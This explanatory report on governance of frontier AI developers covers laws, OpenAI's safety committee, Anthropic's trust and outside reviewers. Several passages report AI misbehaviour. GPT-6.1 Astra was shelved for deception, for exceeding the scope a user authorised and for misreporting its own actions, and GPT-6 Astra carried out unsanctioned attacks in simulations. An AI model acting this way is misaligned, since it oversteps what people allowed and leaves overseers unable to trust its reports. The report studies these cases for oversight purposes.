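| Rules | Status | Who has the main duties | How the corporate group matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | The developer of the model | Affiliates' revenue helps decide whether the stricter duties apply |
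| EU code of practice | Voluntary since 2025; the AI Act behind it is binding | The company that provides the model | Signatories must assign responsibility for risk throughout their organisation |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Main part not in force in May 2026 | The company responsible for the vehicle or the service | Maximum fines may depend on the turnover of connected companies |

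#### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law counts affiliates' revenue towards this threshold (DLA Piper, 2025).

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. A small lab that Amazon owned outright would therefore count as large from the start, and Amazon couldn't avoid the stricter duties by putting its riskiest model into a new subsidiary with no revenue.

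The test counts an investor's revenue only if the investor controls the lab, however much the lab depends on it. If Amazon instead held 27% of the lab without controlling it, and supplied all its computing, Amazon's revenue wouldn't count. This makes no difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, which both earn far more than $500 million themselves, but it could matter for a younger company that relies on one strategic investor.

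SB 53 requires developers to publish policies and report on risks, but it doesn't make them liable for harm that others do with their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 also lacks several requirements from an earlier bill, including annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, regardless of the parent company's wealth.

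The law could still prevent some of the delays in Google's safety reporting. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a model card for it. A similar delay would probably break the rule today if the model had used enough computing to be covered.

#### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. If that company is a subsidiary, its parent has no separate duty as an owner. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

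Under the safety chapter, signatories promise to decide who oversees severe risks and who manages them, and to give those people enough staff, money and computing power. They also promise to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and to give risk assessors enough independence. These promises address the problem in the multitask model more directly than company law does. They could give the Commission grounds to ask Google whether DeepMind's responsibility team kept enough independence and access when it moved to global affairs.

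The effect of the promises will depend on enforcement. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine the models' providers until August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Google's size, the maximum fine would be billions of euros.

#### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

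Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, one company would have general responsibility for keeping each approved self-driving vehicle safe. A licensed operator would handle problems on journeys with nobody in charge of the car. Both would have to be competent, of good repute and of "good financial standing". The financial requirement could reduce the limited liability problem, because a parent couldn't easily run a robotaxi service through a subsidiary with almost no assets.

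The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give the government misleading safety information or to withhold required information. The maximum prison sentence is five years. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The companies have a defence if they took all reasonable precautions.

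In 2023 Cruise let a paralegal file a crash report that omitted that its car had dragged a person. The British government could require a company to name someone, with their consent, as responsible for its safety information. If the company commits the offence, the named person does too, unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. If a Cruise car had dragged a second person during the three weeks before the suspension, the more serious offence might have applied.

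Senior managers also commit the offence if they agree to it or knowingly let it happen. The Act defines a senior manager as somebody with a significant role in deciding how the company's activities are managed. The definition doesn't expressly require this person to work for the company, so it might cover a parent's executive who helps run the subsidiary. This creates the same difficulty as the Vedanta case, because an executive who takes no part in running the subsidiary runs less risk of prosecution.

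Fines under the Act could be much larger than Cruise's American penalties. Ministers may base the maximum on the turnover of the company and of others connected to it, so a fine on a subsidiary could reflect its parent's size. They would have to set that maximum in separate regulations.

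## Boards, trusts and committees meant to protect safety decisions

Company law lets directors delay a profitable model for safety reasons but rarely requires them to. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore added bodies meant to put safety or a public mission ahead of revenue. DeepMind's founders wanted a nine-member board for the same purpose but did not get it. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board was a weaker attempt.

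Five questions help to judge how much protection such a body gives:

1. Who appoints its members?
2. Who can remove them?
3. What information do they get?
4. Can they stop a release?
5. Who bears the cost if they do?

The fifth question matters because a legal right to halt a launch offers little protection if the people who would lose money from it can force the members out.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

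The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business and owns 26% of it, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Most of the current rules date from October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for not opposing the company's restructuring. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the fuller version of these conditions.

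The foundation's board appoints all the directors of the business and can remove them. It keeps this power as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only the foundation can decide to give up. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, so Microsoft and the other investors can't vote them out.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI foundation. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the business, but he can attend all of its board meetings and gets the same information as its directors.

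The directors of OpenAI's business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance the two. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, called the mission-only rule "a critical foundational requirement".

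On paper, OpenAI's committee has stronger powers than any other body described here, but its access to information is less secure. Kolter sees what managers tell the company's board, and in 2022 Altman didn't tell the directors about Microsoft's test in India. The foundation can also ask for free use of OpenAI's models and staff to support its work, and the foundation's board decides if the business disagrees. The committee could presumably use this right to run its own tests, but the engineers it borrowed would still work for Altman.

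The foundation would also lose money in a halt. Nolan reported that Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, which implies that the foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 2% would have cost the foundation $2.6 billion that it could otherwise have spent on charitable grants. The mission-only rule may not remove this pressure, because a director could sincerely believe that the grants also serve the mission.

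Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. OpenAI has to train these directors every year on their separate duties. Delaware also required at least two foundation directors to stay off the company's board, and Kolter is one of those who do. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

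Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That fairly described the nonprofit's record on releases, though it had once tried to install a new chief executive.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the formal power to do so. No shareholder could remove its members, and Microsoft had neither a vote nor a seat. Four days later, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

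OpenAI's staff did the most to reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The board had told them little about its reasons, and many were loyal to Altman. They also had money at stake. According to press reports at the time, investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman.

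The investors couldn't outvote the board, but they could refuse to buy the shares or invest more money, and they pressed for Altman's return.

Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave OpenAI credible. It offered to hire Altman and, according to the staff letter, had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so employees could have continued much of their work there. DeepMind's founders had neither the computers nor a licence when they were planning to leave Google.

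The board therefore failed on the fifth question. Its independent directors held no shares, while employees and investors stood to lose billions. In their letter, staff claimed that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That may have been a correct reading of the mission, but the board couldn't pursue the mission without the staff.

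An independent review attributed Sam Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so it was not a direct test of a safety veto. A board that halted a single model and explained why might keep its staff, since nobody would have to choose between two leaders. The safety committee has clearer powers under the 2025 terms, but the board is still vulnerable because OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave again and Microsoft's licence runs until 2032.

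### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model was going to power ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope a user had authorised and how it reported its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also described high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

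#### Who decided, and under what rule

Jain explained the decision, but public accounts don't name the person or body that made it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its published procedure for severe risks. Under it, an internal advisory group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch reporting, says the foundation's committee has the final say. Both accounts can be true if Altman decides first and the committee can overrule him.

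Nobody has reported that the committee voted on GPT-6.1 Astra or used its power to halt it. OpenAI's public explanation doesn't cite any threshold in the framework that the model had crossed. OpenAI seems to have applied an internal standard. This is an encouraging sign of its intentions, but outsiders can't check that it will apply the same standard next time.

#### What it cost

OpenAI hasn't published a figure for the cost of scrapping Astra 6.1. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the news came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Investors also seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

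OpenAI's loss from shelving the model was probably moderate. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it planned to build later versions on the same base model as the shelved one, so its work on the base model wasn't wasted. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

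OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. A business that lets a model work on its files will soon notice if the model exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. In the multitask model, preventing such faults counts as safety that helps sales. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch date over a fault that customers would see, but weaker evidence that it would do so over a danger they wouldn't notice, such as help with making a weapon.

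Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, similarly said that the real test of a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit "becomes costly" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust is supposed to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share with no economic value that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' company controls the election of the other three through its 50.1% of general votes.

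Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Trustees serve one-year terms, so one who displeases the others can lose the seat fairly quickly. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous essay written before the company filed its prospectus, loops (2026) complained that the trust agreement was not public. The agreement might include other ways to remove a trustee or dissolve the trust. Two weeks later, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

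#### Whether the trust can stop a release

The trust apparently can't stop a release directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus rules out any trustee authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz reported that the trust can block important decisions, but didn't establish that these include releases. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic to leave a decision on a dangerous model to its board.

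The trustees would need to learn about the problem, then persuade or replace the directors they had elected. Their directors would then have to outvote the others and instruct the management. This could work for a danger that builds up over months, but it would probably be too slow for a dispute in the week before a launch.

Vacant seats can make it even harder for the trust to stop a release. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats had been vacant since May. The board therefore had three directors from the trust and three others, who were the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investors' director. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the casting vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. With the votes of his sister and the investors' director, he could have pushed through a release that all three of the trust's directors opposed.

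The trust has some ways to learn about a danger early. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the committee's members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both directors.

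#### Doubts about the trustees

Frazier called the structure one of the most interesting experiments he had seen in corporate governance, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees. This may have ensured that the trustees believed in Anthropic's mission, but it raises doubts about how freely they would oppose the founders.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four trustees as of October. Neil Buddy Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve and Stubbs is a physicist. All four are accomplished and probably quite independent, but none made their name in AI safety, although Anthropic has described the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social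 enterprise. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body, "not an AI safety body".

A fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to avoid conflict with its managers, even without owning shares. A rule barring trustees from taking jobs at the company for a few years would remove that concern.

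Anthropic has responded to critics by saying that the trustees are independent of both management and investors and provide "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". It told investors that the provisions for changing the structure exist to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Those provisions include the one Mowshowitz found, which lets founders and employees together overrule the trust. As with OpenAI in 2023, the people best placed to override the safety body therefore work for the company and own part of it.

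#### Protection from investors

The structure protects Anthropic's managers from outside investors, but does much less to protect safety decisions from the managers. Amazon, Google and the public shareholders who bought in November can't vote out the directors. If Anthropic delayed a model, the shareholders would bear most of the cost and could do little except sell their shares. The founders would also lose money, although they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

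If most of the remaining founders can't agree on how to use their 50.1% of the votes, those votes generally follow the vote of ordinary shareholders, according to Popular AI. A serious split among the founders over safety could therefore let public shareholders decide on the directors outside the trust's control.

Nobody has publicly reported Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust delaying or stopping a model's release. The company's managers may have released nothing the trustees objected to, or the trustees may have been reluctant to use their power.

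### Safety officers inside a subsidiary

A subsidiary can also appoint a senior safety officer who reports to its board. Steve Kenner, who had a veto at Cruise, came close to having this role. Such an officer has the best information of anyone discussed here, because engineers can report problems directly to them and they can see raw test results months before a launch.

The weakness of a safety officer's veto is that a parent that controls the board can replace the officer, who has nobody independent to appeal to. An officer who vetoes a launch also puts the unit's funding at risk. Kenner's veto at Cruise did not become a public test of this, because regulators were watching the company closely for most of the time he had it.

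Banks offer a model for protecting a safety officer. Under European Union law, a bank can't remove its head of risk management without the approval of its board, acting in its supervisory role. At an AI subsidiary with the same rule, the parent's own appointees would approve the dismissal. The approval would therefore have to come from someone the parent doesn't control, or the parent would at least have to give a regulator its reasons.

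### Outside reviewers

METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates advanced AI models, has no vote at any developer. In October 2026 it published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that the public version left out, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from the outside.

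If METR is right, Anthropic's conclusion will become less reliable as its models improve, because the main reason to believe it was the models' limited capability. No Anthropic trustee or director is known to have said this publicly. METR could say it because it had seen private evidence and was free to publish an unfavourable view.

But METR couldn't make Anthropic act on its findings, and its review came about three months after the date the risk claim applied to. Anthropic also decided what METR could see. A reviewer that depends on a developer for access may soften its criticism to be invited back, though there's little sign of that here.

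The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has the same limit. Jackson wrote that on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra was already in public use. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it described as real.

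| | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust | Safety officer in a subsidiary | METR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints? | The foundation's board | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | The subsidiary's board or chief executive | METR chooses its own staff; the developer decides whether to let them in |
| Who can remove? | The foundation's board | The other trustees, at the end of a one-year term; the full rules were not public in early October 2026 | The parent, through the board | The developer can end its access |
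| What information? | Everything that the company's directors get | Advance notice of some actions | Early test results | Whatever the developer shares, including some private evidence |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes | Only through the directors | Only with a veto, as at Cruise | No |
| Who bears the cost? | Shareholders, including the foundation | Shareholders, but not the trustees | The subsidiary and its parent | Nobody directly, since it has no power to delay |

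### Proposals for stronger protection

#### Funding fixed for several years

A parent could promise its unit a budget for several years, as Alphabet did with its $5 billion for Waymo. An independent company such as Anthropic can get a similar effect by keeping a large cash reserve. The parent could keep some power over a badly run unit by reserving the right to withhold money after a serious safety failure. Even with a promised budget, bonuses, shares and milestone payments could reward an early launch.

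#### Pay that doesn't depend on launches

Launch bonuses are simple to remove at a division or a wholly owned subsidiary. Removing the financial incentive to launch is harder at OpenAI and Anthropic, where employees own shares. Suppose the head of safety has $10 million in shares and a delay would cut the company's value by 2%. The delay would cost that person $200,000, even if they were paid a flat salary.

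A company could pay its safety staff mostly in cash, or give them shares they can't sell for five years, which leaves time for a hidden fault to come to light and lower the price. Neither would have prevented the revolt of 2023, because nearly the whole staff took part. Changing everyone's pay would cost much more, and a company that did so alone would lose people to its rivals.

#### A veto outside the business line

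A release veto is the only one of these measures that can stop a launch when everyone in charge of it wants to go ahead. Whoever holds the veto needs access to the model, which DeepMind's responsibility team feared losing when Google moved the team. OpenAI's committee is the closest existing example of an independent veto. The committee's use of its veto would be easier to judge if OpenAI published, after each major release, whether the committee had voted and what evidence it had seen.

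A veto can also fail because its holder expects to lose. A committee that remembers how OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and then had to reinstate him may approve a model it has doubts about to avoid provoking staff and investors. It could reduce that risk by setting release conditions months in advance, before anyone announces a date. Developers and investors would then know what to expect, and a halt would look less like an attack on the chief executive.

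#### Protected reporting to regulators

Protected reporting lets employees tell a regulator about a danger without risking their jobs. It would probably have helped most in the Cruise case, where more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the briefings began. Any one of them could have told the DMV what Cruise's managers had left out. Even with protection, they might not have done so, because they may have assumed that the managers would tell the regulators.

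California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks when they report such risks to the authorities. Other employees, such as engineers who come across a problem, may have to rely on other laws.

Protected reporting is the easiest of the four measures to adopt widely because it costs the company little and doesn't depend on the parent's goodwill. But it gives regulators information without giving them power to act on it. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and similar laws, a company can be punished for hiding a danger in a car, but few governments can yet order a developer to hold back a language model.

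### Do these bodies have the knowledge and the right to decide?

Some people argue that an outside committee would make safety decisions worse because its members would work part time, see a model late and depend on the developers' summaries. They may approve everything because they can't find the faults, or block a useful model because a test result alarmed them. Hassabis prefers influence inside Google partly for this reason.

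A committee has to judge whether the developers' evidence supports their claim that a model is safe, which is a narrower job than building the model and doesn't require knowing more about it than they do. METR did this for Anthropic's risk report without building any of the models. Committee members can also be experts. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, while working at OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Someone who says that publicly when he joins a board is unlikely to approve a release if he doesn't understand the tests.

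The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer, because nobody elected Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's committee, and their decisions could keep a valuable tool from hundreds of millions of people. Jackson thought OpenAI was right to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, but he called it "negligent and naive" to rely on private companies to make such decisions and wanted governments to assess new models before release.

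The committee's members are unelected, but if they lost their veto, the decision would go back to Altman, who is also unelected. A power to delay also needs less justification than a power to run the company, because a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release. California's elected attorney general provides some public oversight of OpenAI. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review changes of control, and can take disputes over the agreement to court. These powers don't give voters a say over any particular model, but they make it harder for OpenAI to abolish the committee quietly.

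Jackson's proposal would give decisions more legitimacy and, like the watchdog Hassabis called for, would apply to competitors too. Until governments have that power, a company could limit its committee's power to match the committee's weaker mandate. For example, a halt could expire after 60 days unless the committee renewed it and published its reasons, without dangerous technical details. Staff and investors would then have an explanation they could challenge, which OpenAI's board never properly gave them in 2023.
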